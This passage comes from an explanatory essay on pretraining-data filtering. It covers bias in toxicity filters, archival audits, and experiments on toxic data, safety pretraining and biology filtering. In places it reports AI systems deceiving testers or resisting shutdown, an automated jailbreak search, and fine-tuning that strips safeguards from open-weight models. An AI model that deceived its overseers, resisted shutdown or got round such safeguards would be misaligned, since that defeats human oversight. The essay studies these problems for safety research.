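Outsiders can test Dolma's classifiers because the Allen Institute released them. Many other developers disclose much less. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and the corpora behind them. It identified eight approaches to harmful text, from block lists of websites to unexplained references to a company's safety policy. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, it found no mention of a method. Early reports often included code or a copy of the data, but most of the recent ones did not.

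They then tested seven filters they could reproduce. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl and found the named people in them who had Wikipedia pages. They looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions of these people each filter would remove. In their results, "post-colonial" roughly covers people from formerly colonized countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

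| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
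| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the five harm filters removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men of the same origin, apart from one tie. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. The higher rates therefore do not necessarily mean that the filters were wrong more often about women. A builder may want to exclude pornography, but a model trained on the filtered text would learn a little less about women in general unless the builder added other text about them.

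The harm filters also often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Filtering for quality was a poor substitute for filtering for harm. The quality filter that favoured pages like those linked from Reddit removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

The benchmark covers only people prominent enough for a Wikipedia page, so it can't measure what happens to text about people like the memoirist's friends. Its percentages for the harm filters are also shares of sentences, whereas C4's builders removed whole documents, so the loss would be larger.

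### Asking people about the flagged text

Those figures don't measure whether readers would agree with the filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two people to judge some of the text flagged in their study. They took sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin from another Common Crawl sample of about 103,000 documents. They ran four filters on these sentences: C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from abusive forums that Reddit had banned. They also ran three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while it is in use.

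| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Mentions of men flagged | Mentions of women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
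| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are far higher than those in the earlier benchmark, mainly because of the choice of sentences. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. (This description can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would then add up to at least 100%, and they add up to 77%.) The figure of 76.8% therefore means that, within this selected set, sentences about transgender people were much more likely to contain a word from C4's list, which is made up largely of sexual terms. It does not mean that the list would remove three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

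Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems flag marginalized groups too often. Their table supports this for C4's list and the guardrails, but the Hatebase list and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. It is also unclear how many of the flagged sentences were pornographic, and so how many flags were mistakes.

Their most extreme result needs the same caution. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates this high could come from a few sites repeating the same advertisement, and someone would have to rule that out before drawing conclusions about Central Americans.

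The study also gives some idea of what filters miss. Of 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" classifications concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters was designed to detect.

For the human check, two linguistics undergraduates read 500 sentences. They decided whether to remove each one and could then describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guardrails. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information. Dolma's classifier had flagged one of these, which described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

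The 88.5% figure probably overstates the share of a filter's removals that are mistaken. The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a filter is probably most likely to be wrong on those. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but because they usually chose to keep a sentence, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Their agreement score, which corrects for chance, was only 0.46.

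They also saw single sentences without the pages around them, which may explain some puzzling decisions. The study lists an advertisement for webcam performers as a sentence to remove, because it objectified the performers, but an advertisement for call girls as one to keep, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. A reader with the whole page could at least tell whether it was advertising sexual services or discussing them.

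The study shows that two careful readers, asked about both the harm of keeping a text and the harm of removing it, rejected most of the systems' decisions on hard cases. Asking about both harms is the study's most useful contribution, because asking only whether a text is toxic ignores the harm of losing it.

### An audit at the US National Archives

Archivists faced a similar problem with paper records. Starting in 1999, the CIA, the Air Force and other agencies re-examined records already open to the public at the US National Archives. The agencies and the Archives' own staff withdrew at least 25,315 records that they believed might still contain secrets. After the researcher Matthew Aid complained, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees government classification, investigated. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) covers a sample of 1,353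 withdrawn records.

The auditors called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the record clearly met the standard for secrecy. They called it inappropriate if none of it did, or if the agency had broken the rules for reclassifying it, and questionable if they needed more evidence. Overall, 64% of the sampled withdrawals were appropriate, 12% questionable and 24% inappropriate. The results varied a great deal between reviews:

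| Review | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, records found on the internet | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

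The overall figure of 24% is misleading because the auditors sampled small reviews much more heavily than large ones. The emergency agency's 134 records were under 1% of the withdrawals in these five reviews but about two-fifths of the inappropriate ones in the sample. The auditors faulted them all on procedure, regardless of content. Weighting each review by the number of records it withdrew lowers the inappropriate share to about 12% and raises the questionable share to 17%. The sample of 500 sentences would need a similar correction because it includes extra disputed cases.

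Some of the CIA's mistakes resemble those of a word-list filter. Its reviewers withdrew many records just because they contained the word "intelligence", even when they didn't refer to the agency. The auditors accepted many withdrawals that depended on one CIA official's name in a list of people who had received copies. The CIA also deliberately withdrew harmless records to hide which ones contained secrets.

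The auditors' main complaint about judgment was that agencies asked whether they could keep a record secret but seldom whether they should. Some of the information had already been published, so withdrawing it achieved little and might have drawn attention to it. The question mattered a great deal at the Kennedy Library, where the auditors found 98% of the sampled withdrawals appropriate. Yet when other agencies examined 405 records that the library's staff had identified in one project, they decided that 319 could be released in full.

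The audit was also difficult to carry out. Some boxes were missing, so the auditors took the next relevant box on the shelf. Agencies had counted withdrawals differently, by page, document or paper tab, and often had no record of why an earlier reviewer had released something. The Archives later published counts of new withdrawals, as in its *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals*. A corpus builder can avoid most of these difficulties by saving each removed document with its address, its score and the rule that flagged it.

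### A procedure for auditing a filter

An audit of a pretraining filter could combine the archives' sampling by category with the students' questions about harm. It would have five steps.

1. **Divide the removed documents by group and by kind of harm.** In the invented crawl, the group with the 6% false-positive rate accounts for only 2.4% of flagged documents, so a single random sample would contain few of theirs. The builder should draw a separate sample for each category and record how many documents the category contains.

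2. **Show reviewers the context.** Reviewers should see each document with its surrounding thread or page, its address and its date. They should include people who know the group's language, and they should not see the filter's score, which might sway them.

3. **Ask what harm would follow from keeping the document and what harm would follow from removing it.** For the court judgment, they would weigh the family's exposure against the loss of the judge's reasoning. Reviewers answer both questions before they vote, and the builder records any disagreement.

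4. **Scale the results back up.** Suppose reviewers read 400 flagged documents from the group and find 347 acceptable, then read 400 from everyone else and find 273 acceptable. The group had 684,000 flagged documents, so about 593,000 of them were acceptable, or roughly 6% of the acceptable documents it wrote. The same calculation gives about 2% for everyone else. With three reviewers per document and two minutes per reading, this would take 80 hours.

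5. **Sample the documents that the filter kept.** Otherwise the builder learns nothing about recall. In the invented crawl only about one kept document in 970 is harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would turn up about ten. A second detector, such as a guardrail, can pick out likely misses for people to read, but the builder still needs some random documents in case both systems share a blind spot.

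The precision a builder should demand depends on how bad it is to keep a harmful document compared with losing an acceptable one, which the audit doesn't measure. The hypothetical filter removes 2.2 acceptable documents for every harmful one, so using it is worthwhile only if keeping a harmful document is, on average, more than 2.2 times as bad as losing an acceptable one. For the group with the higher error rate, it would have to be more than 6.6 times as bad. A builder could easily defend either ratio if the harmful documents were working instructions for a poison, but would struggle to defend 6.6 if they were rude jokes. To set the threshold, the builder should apply the same test to the documents just above it, since those are the ones a small change would restore.

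## Testing whether the model still recognizes harm

An audit shows which documents a filter removed and whether people agree with the removals, but not how the resulting model will behave. Even if every reviewer agrees that the racist forum thread is abusive, a model trained without such threads might be worse at spotting abuse. Builders can only find out by training models with and without those threads.

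A filter could change several things at once. The model may write abuse less often, which is what most builders want. It may also get worse at recognizing abuse, which would make it a poor comment moderator and might keep it from detecting abuse in its own answers. Or it may label a threat correctly but be unable to explain why it is one. Any of these effects can differ between the base model and the post-trained model that people use.

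### Toxicity filters in 2023

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on text that differed in age, source or filtering. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document in a version of C4 without its word-list filter. They used Perspective, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments, which gives scores from 0 to 1. For each of five thresholds, they trained a model on the documents that scored below it. They trained another model on an "inverse" selection that dropped only the least toxic documents.

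The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text and were also the worst at identifying it. The inverse filter gave the best identification on every test set. Filtering also affected subjects that have nothing to do with toxicity, as the average results on about 30 sets of questions show:

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
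| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The heavier filters leave less text to train on, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the loss in question answering. It is a poor explanation for the loss in toxicity identification, because a quality filter that discarded more than half of C4 made the models about 2% better at identifying toxicity, though it also made them generate more toxic text.

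Text that Perspective rates as toxic overlaps with good writing. In the Pile, the books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, along with some of the highest quality scores. Leaving out the books lowered toxic generation by 6.2% and toxicity identification by 1.3%. Leaving out the Common Crawl pages, which were more than a quarter of the corpus, lowered generation by 2.1% and identification by 1.9%. These changes are modest. On one of the harder hate speech tests, for example, the model trained without Common Crawl scored 85.3 instead of 88.7.

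The researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing identification, so the differences between models persisted even after direct training on the task. But they trained only one model per condition, and they used Perspective both to filter the text and to score most of the models' output. A model can do well on such a test by avoiding whatever Perspective rates as toxic. They recommended protecting identification during pretraining and using later methods to reduce toxic output. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model that has seen more toxic text.

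### Adding 4chan to the corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Their argument starts from the observation that a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A network has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so the directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity is close to the one for, say, medical language, pushing the model away from toxicity will also disturb what it writes about medicine.

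They call this overlap entanglement. For a feature i it is

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other feature j

where v(i) is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so a feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other's. It is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others, and 1 for a direction that coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. Three directions spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20 degrees of each other, the third can stand at 80 degrees to both. Its entanglement then drops to 0.17, while theirs rises to 0.94.

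Li and colleagues first trained a toy network that had to fit twelve features, each a short repeating sequence, into four dimensions. When the network saw few examples of some sequences, those features were more entangled than the rest. As the examples became more common, the entanglement fell sharply toward the average. They guessed that a clean corpus would likewise leave toxicity entangled with other features, and that a model trained on it would have no separate toxicity direction to correct.

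They tested the guess on Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model design from the Allen Institute. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to a fixed amount of C4, creating corpora that ranged from 0% to 25% 4chan in steps of five percentage points. The corpora contained 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each from different random starts.

Models trained on more 4chan text were steadily better at detecting toxicity. The researchers tested this on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 demographic groups, by asking each model whether a statement was toxic and comparing its answer with human labels. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on each model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan were on average about one percentage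 point more accurate than those on the clean model. More of its heads also had highly accurate probes, which is more useful because a later correction works on those heads.

The correction they studied most is steering, which shifts the activations of 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction, by a small or large amount, while the model writes. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the output's average toxicity on prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke abuse. Perspective scored the toxicity, here from 0 to 100. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

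| Correction | Share of 4chan | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
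| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before steering, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering reversed that order, lowering the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by 33 points and the clean model's by only 5, at almost the same loss. Steering helped less once 4chan data exceeded 10%, but the steered models above that level were still less toxic than the clean one.

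### How much the 4chan result supports

The result is striking and probably real for these models. The DPO rows matter more to builders than the steering rows, because many builders use DPO or something like it and few deploy steered models. With another standard method, training on examples of good answers, the difference was much smaller, with ToxiGen scores of 37.6 with 10% 4chan data and 39.3 without.

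Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model gave the correct next token a little over half its previous probability. Comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering both have a loss near 2.87. At that loss, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but the clean model is slightly less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen, and if they also used those probes for steering, ToxiGen was the easier test.

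They also attacked the models with an automated search for text strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the search succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. With a sample that size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

4chan also differs from C4 in ways other than toxicity. Its posts are short, slangy and argumentative, and a model that has read millions of them may be better with short, informal statements like those in the tests. The experiment did not include a model trained on the same quantity of harmless forum posts, which would have separated the two explanations. The experiment also does not show that toxicity was less entangled in Olmo. The researchers inferred this from the probes, because nobody can list all the features of a real language model.

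The models were small, and they scored between 31% and 33% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. C4 itself contains a few hateful pages, as Mendu and colleagues found, so even the "clean" model had seen some. The amounts of 4chan text added were very large, with the smallest roughly twenty times the natural level. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping toxic text in the corpus than for keeping any particular amount.

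Perspective is again a weak point, at least for the output scores. It may give a low score to a veiled threat and a high one to the memoirist's affectionate slurs. If DPO or steering led a model to hint instead of swear, the change would look like an improvement on these tests.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a different way to reduce toxic output, which is to estimate how much each training example contributes to it and suppress the influence of the worst examples during training. Combined with standard post-training, this method produced models 10 to 30 times less toxic than untreated ones. These models had no internal direction representing toxicity, so a model doesn't need a clear concept of toxicity to avoid producing it. That could satisfy a builder who cares only about output, but not one who also wants to use the model as a moderator.

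After filtering, a model may still recognize a subject better than it recognizes a tone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining and then used probes to test whether the models could still tell medical words from others. They could, almost as well as unfiltered models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model only has to separate what it has seen from what it hasn't. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Separating seen from unseen text doesn't work for toxicity, because the words of an insult also appear in harmless text, and the model has to learn what makes the insult different. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that the difference between knowledge and a tendency to behave badly also puzzles researchers who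 filter out dangerous science.

The court judgment and the forum thread contain the same slurs. A model trained on neither can still learn that slurs are unusual, which would let it flag both documents but not tell them apart.

### Good examples and bad ones

Builders can also add text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using text about AI systems misbehaving, such as by deceiving their testers or resisting shutdown. They worried that a model might learn from such stories how an AI is expected to act. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, then described thousands of situations to each model and had it choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action.

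| Pretraining text | Misbehaving choices, main questions | Misbehaving choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. A fifth model, trained with both the filter and the good examples, did about as well as the one trained with the good examples alone. Many of the good examples are stories in which an AI considers a bad action and rejects it, so the temptation and the refusal appear together. A judgment that quotes racist posts and explains what is wrong with them has much the same structure.

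The comparison is a little unfair to filtering. The filter was a blocklist that removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a builder removed only the bad examples. The good stories also closely matched the test, since Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 of them for each main question. They wrote none for the held-out questions, but the improvement there was just as large relative to the starting point, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Still, all the questions had two options and came from one kind of source, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run per condition.

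All four models then had identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose badly 34% of the time, and the one trained on stories of good behaviour 9%. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour had started out worse than the unfiltered one but now did better. The researchers suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may apply here, namely that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Each model was run only once, so this is only tentative evidence. The study also concerns how an AI sees its own role, which may not work the same way as its habits of speech about other people.

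### Image models respond differently

Filtering lowered harmful output in an experiment with image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of up to about eight million images, varying the share of unsafe images, such as those showing nudity or violence. They then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them written to elicit unsafe images. With no unsafe images in training, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. That share rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, to 25.5% at 5%, and to 26.4% at 9.6%. The pattern held across four separate classifiers, and the filtered model's images were no worse in quality.

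On ordinary prompts, about 1% of every model's images were unsafe, so the filter made a difference only when someone was trying to get around it. In those cases, 13.6% of the images were unsafe even with the strictest filter, which dropped any training image that at least one of the four classifiers flagged. The researchers think the model was combining harmless things it had learned into harmful pictures.

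Later training undid part of the gain. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a small collection of attractive images that all four classifiers had rated safe, and every model became less safe. The cleanest model worsened the most, from 16.6% unsafe to 25.3%. It was still the safest of the full-sized models, but its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

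This contradicts the 4chan experiment less than it seems to. The base language model trained on 4chan data was also more toxic than the clean one, and it became less toxic only after a correction aimed at toxicity. The image models got no such correction, and nobody tested whether they could recognize harm. The breakdown by category is perhaps more relevant to text. Sexual images and nudity depended strongly on the share of unsafe training images, whereas hateful and humiliating images showed no significant trend. Whether a picture humiliates someone depends on context, so a filter that removes pictures one at a time may not remove what the model has learned about humiliation.

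### Larger language models

No one seems to have directly repeated the 4chan experiment on a much larger language model yet. Several groups have run experiments similar enough to be useful, but none isolates the effect of raw toxic text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, more than twenty times as much text as Li and colleagues used. One model saw only safe text. The others also saw refusals and harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, starting at the beginning of training or after 20% or 60% of it. The safe-only model was the least safe of the base models under ordinary use. The earlier the additions began, the better probes separated safe from harmful text, though the difference was small unless the researchers had also marked harmful passages with a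 special tag. This fits the idea that models need some acquaintance with harm, but no model in the study trained on the original harmful pages, so it can't show whether those pages would have helped.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) came closer to a clean comparison, using 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on all the data. A second trained on the same data without the documents that a classifier rated harmful, which held 5.5% of the tokens. Others trained on all the data plus short first-person comments that a language model wrote from a list of values, inserted into a tenth of the documents. After identical post-training, the models trained with comments from the start did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model at following the listed values, choosing well in moral dilemmas and resisting attempts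 to extract harmful answers.

In one variation of a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents. It then followed the stated values about as poorly as a model trained without comments, though it resisted attacks slightly better. Learning the values seems to depend on learning the harmful text along with the comments, at least at that size. Minder and colleagues did not test whether any of their models could identify or explain abuse, so the study provides more evidence about how the models behave than about whether they recognize harm.

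### A paired-model test

Builders should test their own filters, because the published studies disagree and none tested the exact filter another builder would use. The basic method is to train small models with and without the filter, keeping everything else the same, which can cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

At least three corpora are useful: the unfiltered text, the filtered text, and the filtered text plus examples from the builder's list of what the model must recognize, such as judgments, rebuttals and a limited number of whole threads. To keep the totals equal, the builder should replace what the filter removes with acceptable text of the same type, such as harmless forum posts for abusive ones. This fixes the main flaw in the 4chan comparison. The other documents should appear in the same order in every run. Minder and colleagues did this by leaving the harmful documents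 in place and excluding them from the learning signal.

Hateful pages are so rare that small models trained with and without them may be impossible to tell apart. A fourth corpus with ten times the natural amount would make any effect easier to detect. If even that makes no difference to how well the model recognizes harm, the builder probably doesn't need to worry about excluding the pages.

Each corpus needs about three models, trained from different random starts, to show how much results vary by chance. If two models trained on the same corpus differ by three percentage points, a two-point gap between corpora could also be due to chance. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 processors, or at most 192 processor-hours. Twelve such models would take up to about 2,300 processor-hours, or roughly $7,000 at $3 an hour, before post-training. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter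 models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours.

The builder should put every model through the full post-training sequence planned for it and test it after each stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took copies of one partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After the first stage of post-training, the two scored within about a point of each other, so a builder who stopped testing there would have judged them equivalent. The second stage, identical for both, lowered the web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the other copy's by 24.0. The last test should follow some harmless extra training, for example on arithmetic, because customers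 often do this and it can weaken what post-training added.

The builder should count abuse in the model's output separately for ordinary prompts and for prompts that try to provoke it, since the image experiment found an effect only in the second group. Some prompts should invite threats or contempt without slurs. The builder should score the output with several classifiers other than the one that did the filtering, and have people read a sample.

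Obviously toxic and obviously harmless sentences make the test too easy. It should consist mostly of pairs that share vocabulary: an abusive thread and a court judgment that quotes it, a stranger's slur and a memoirist's use of the same word, or three posts that together make a threat and three that arrange a visit. The builder should report how often a model misses abuse and how often it flags harmless text, with separate figures for each group of writers. With 2,000 items and models that get about 80% right, the difference between two models has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, not counting variation between runs.

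In the explanation test, the model has to write who is being harmed and how. For the caption of the Duluth postcard, its answer should explain what the picture recorded and why selling it was an insult to the dead. Readers who don't know which model wrote an answer can grade it, and some of them should know the subject. One-billion-parameter models write too poorly for this test, so the builder will need at least one pair of larger models, or can test the small models on choosing the better of two explanations.

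The builder should decide how much loss is acceptable before seeing any scores. After that, most results point to a fairly clear response:

| Abuse in output, filtered against unfiltered | Recognition | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Unchanged | Keep the filter |
| Lower | Worse | Try the corpus with restored examples; if that fails, use a separate model for moderation |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Keep the filter only if it has another purpose, such as protecting private persons |
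| Unchanged or higher | Worse | Drop the filter or narrow it |

If the model still recognizes harm but explains it less well, the corpus probably lacks text that discusses harm, and the builder should first check how many court judgments, histories and museum pages the filter removed.

Tests on small models can understate the difference between corpora. On Minder and colleagues' moral dilemmas, the advantage of comments over unfiltered text was about 2 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 18 points for a larger model trained on five times as much text. A builder with enough compute should run the test at two sizes and see whether the gap grows. A builder who can run only the smaller size should not take a difference near zero as evidence that the filter is harmless.

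## Removing hazardous knowledge

Builders remove hazardous knowledge to keep the model ignorant of it, and experiments suggest that filtering can do this fairly well. Ignorance is a drawback when they remove toxic text, because the model may become worse at recognizing abuse.

The difference probably comes from how much a person or a model has to know to do harm. Anyone who speaks English can insult a neighbour, and a model can assemble a threat from ordinary words. But a laboratory procedure depends on particular materials, quantities and conditions. Fluency in English doesn't supply these details, and someone who is missing one usually can't work it out from the others. Precise facts also tend to appear in relatively few documents, so a builder has some hope of finding most of those documents.

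### Filtering out biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with and without text related to biological threats. They measured only proxy knowledge, meaning fairly harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous ones. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts.

Their filter had two stages:

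1. **A blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the corpus without further checks.
2. **A classifier.** A small model, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to remove.

For the first 500 billion tokens of training, both filtered models used only the blocklist, which removed 8.4% of documents. The models differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific and instructional text. There the "strong" filter again used only the blocklist and removed 9.4% of documents, while the "weak" filter added the second-stage classifier and removed 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training.

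Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio's questions right, compared with an expected 25% from guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one. On a harder version, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 exam subjects outside biology, though the researchers don't make the same claim for biology itself.

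Filtering also remained effective for longer than post-training safeguards. The researchers compared the filtered models with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. The two methods worked about equally well at first. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. When the researchers deliberately trained the models on biology papers, filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the other models' safeguards.

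This durability matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Anyone can train such a model further, and the developer can't recall the copies. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material than computing power, but they did not test this.

### What the filter leaves open

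A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions meant to be easy for a non-expert with the right paper's abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made them worse at this, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood every attack.

A model with a search tool could find such text. The researchers reply that a person with the same tool could find it too. Their reply is reasonable if the person can understand the page, but a novice may need the model mainly to explain it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

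The researchers also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it taught them enough vocabulary to guess better.

The researchers didn't measure the filter's precision on the corpus, so it's unclear how much acceptable text it removed. Its precision must have been low, since hazardous biology can't make up anything like 8.4% of web documents. Even the weak filter, which used the classifier, removed an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and a programmer's question about protecting software. It also removed ordinary medical science, including a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease and a short article on combining antibiotics.

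### Knowledge and propensity

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models trained on some 4chan text were easier to make polite. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the results differ because writing abuse and going along with harmful requests are tendencies that don't require precise knowledge. A model may need to have seen bad behaviour before later training can steer it away. Scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so a model that never sees them has little to build on.

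The researchers call this speculation. To support it, they tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose builders had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. But the biology models and the toxicity models differed in size and training, and the biology models were tested mainly with exam questions, while the toxicity models were tested mainly on their behaviour. A better test would train the same model with each filter and measure both its knowledge and its behaviour.

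The distinction also means that a lack of hazardous knowledge doesn't make a model refuse harmful requests. The model may still try to help a poisoner and get the answer wrong.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Archivists face a similar choice between removing a whole document and removing part of it. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) describes this choice in the review of old US government secrets. The National Archives and nearly all agencies reviewed records "pass-fail", withholding an entire document if a single word had to stay secret. Only the CIA blacked out the secret parts and released the rest, which opened more records but took considerably longer.

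A document filter is pass-fail. Rathi and Radford tested the equivalent of blacking out, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted their models to lose medicine and keep neighbouring subjects such as biology. The method has five steps:

1. **Find medical features.** They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They used language models to describe the features and pick out the medical ones, which left about 600.
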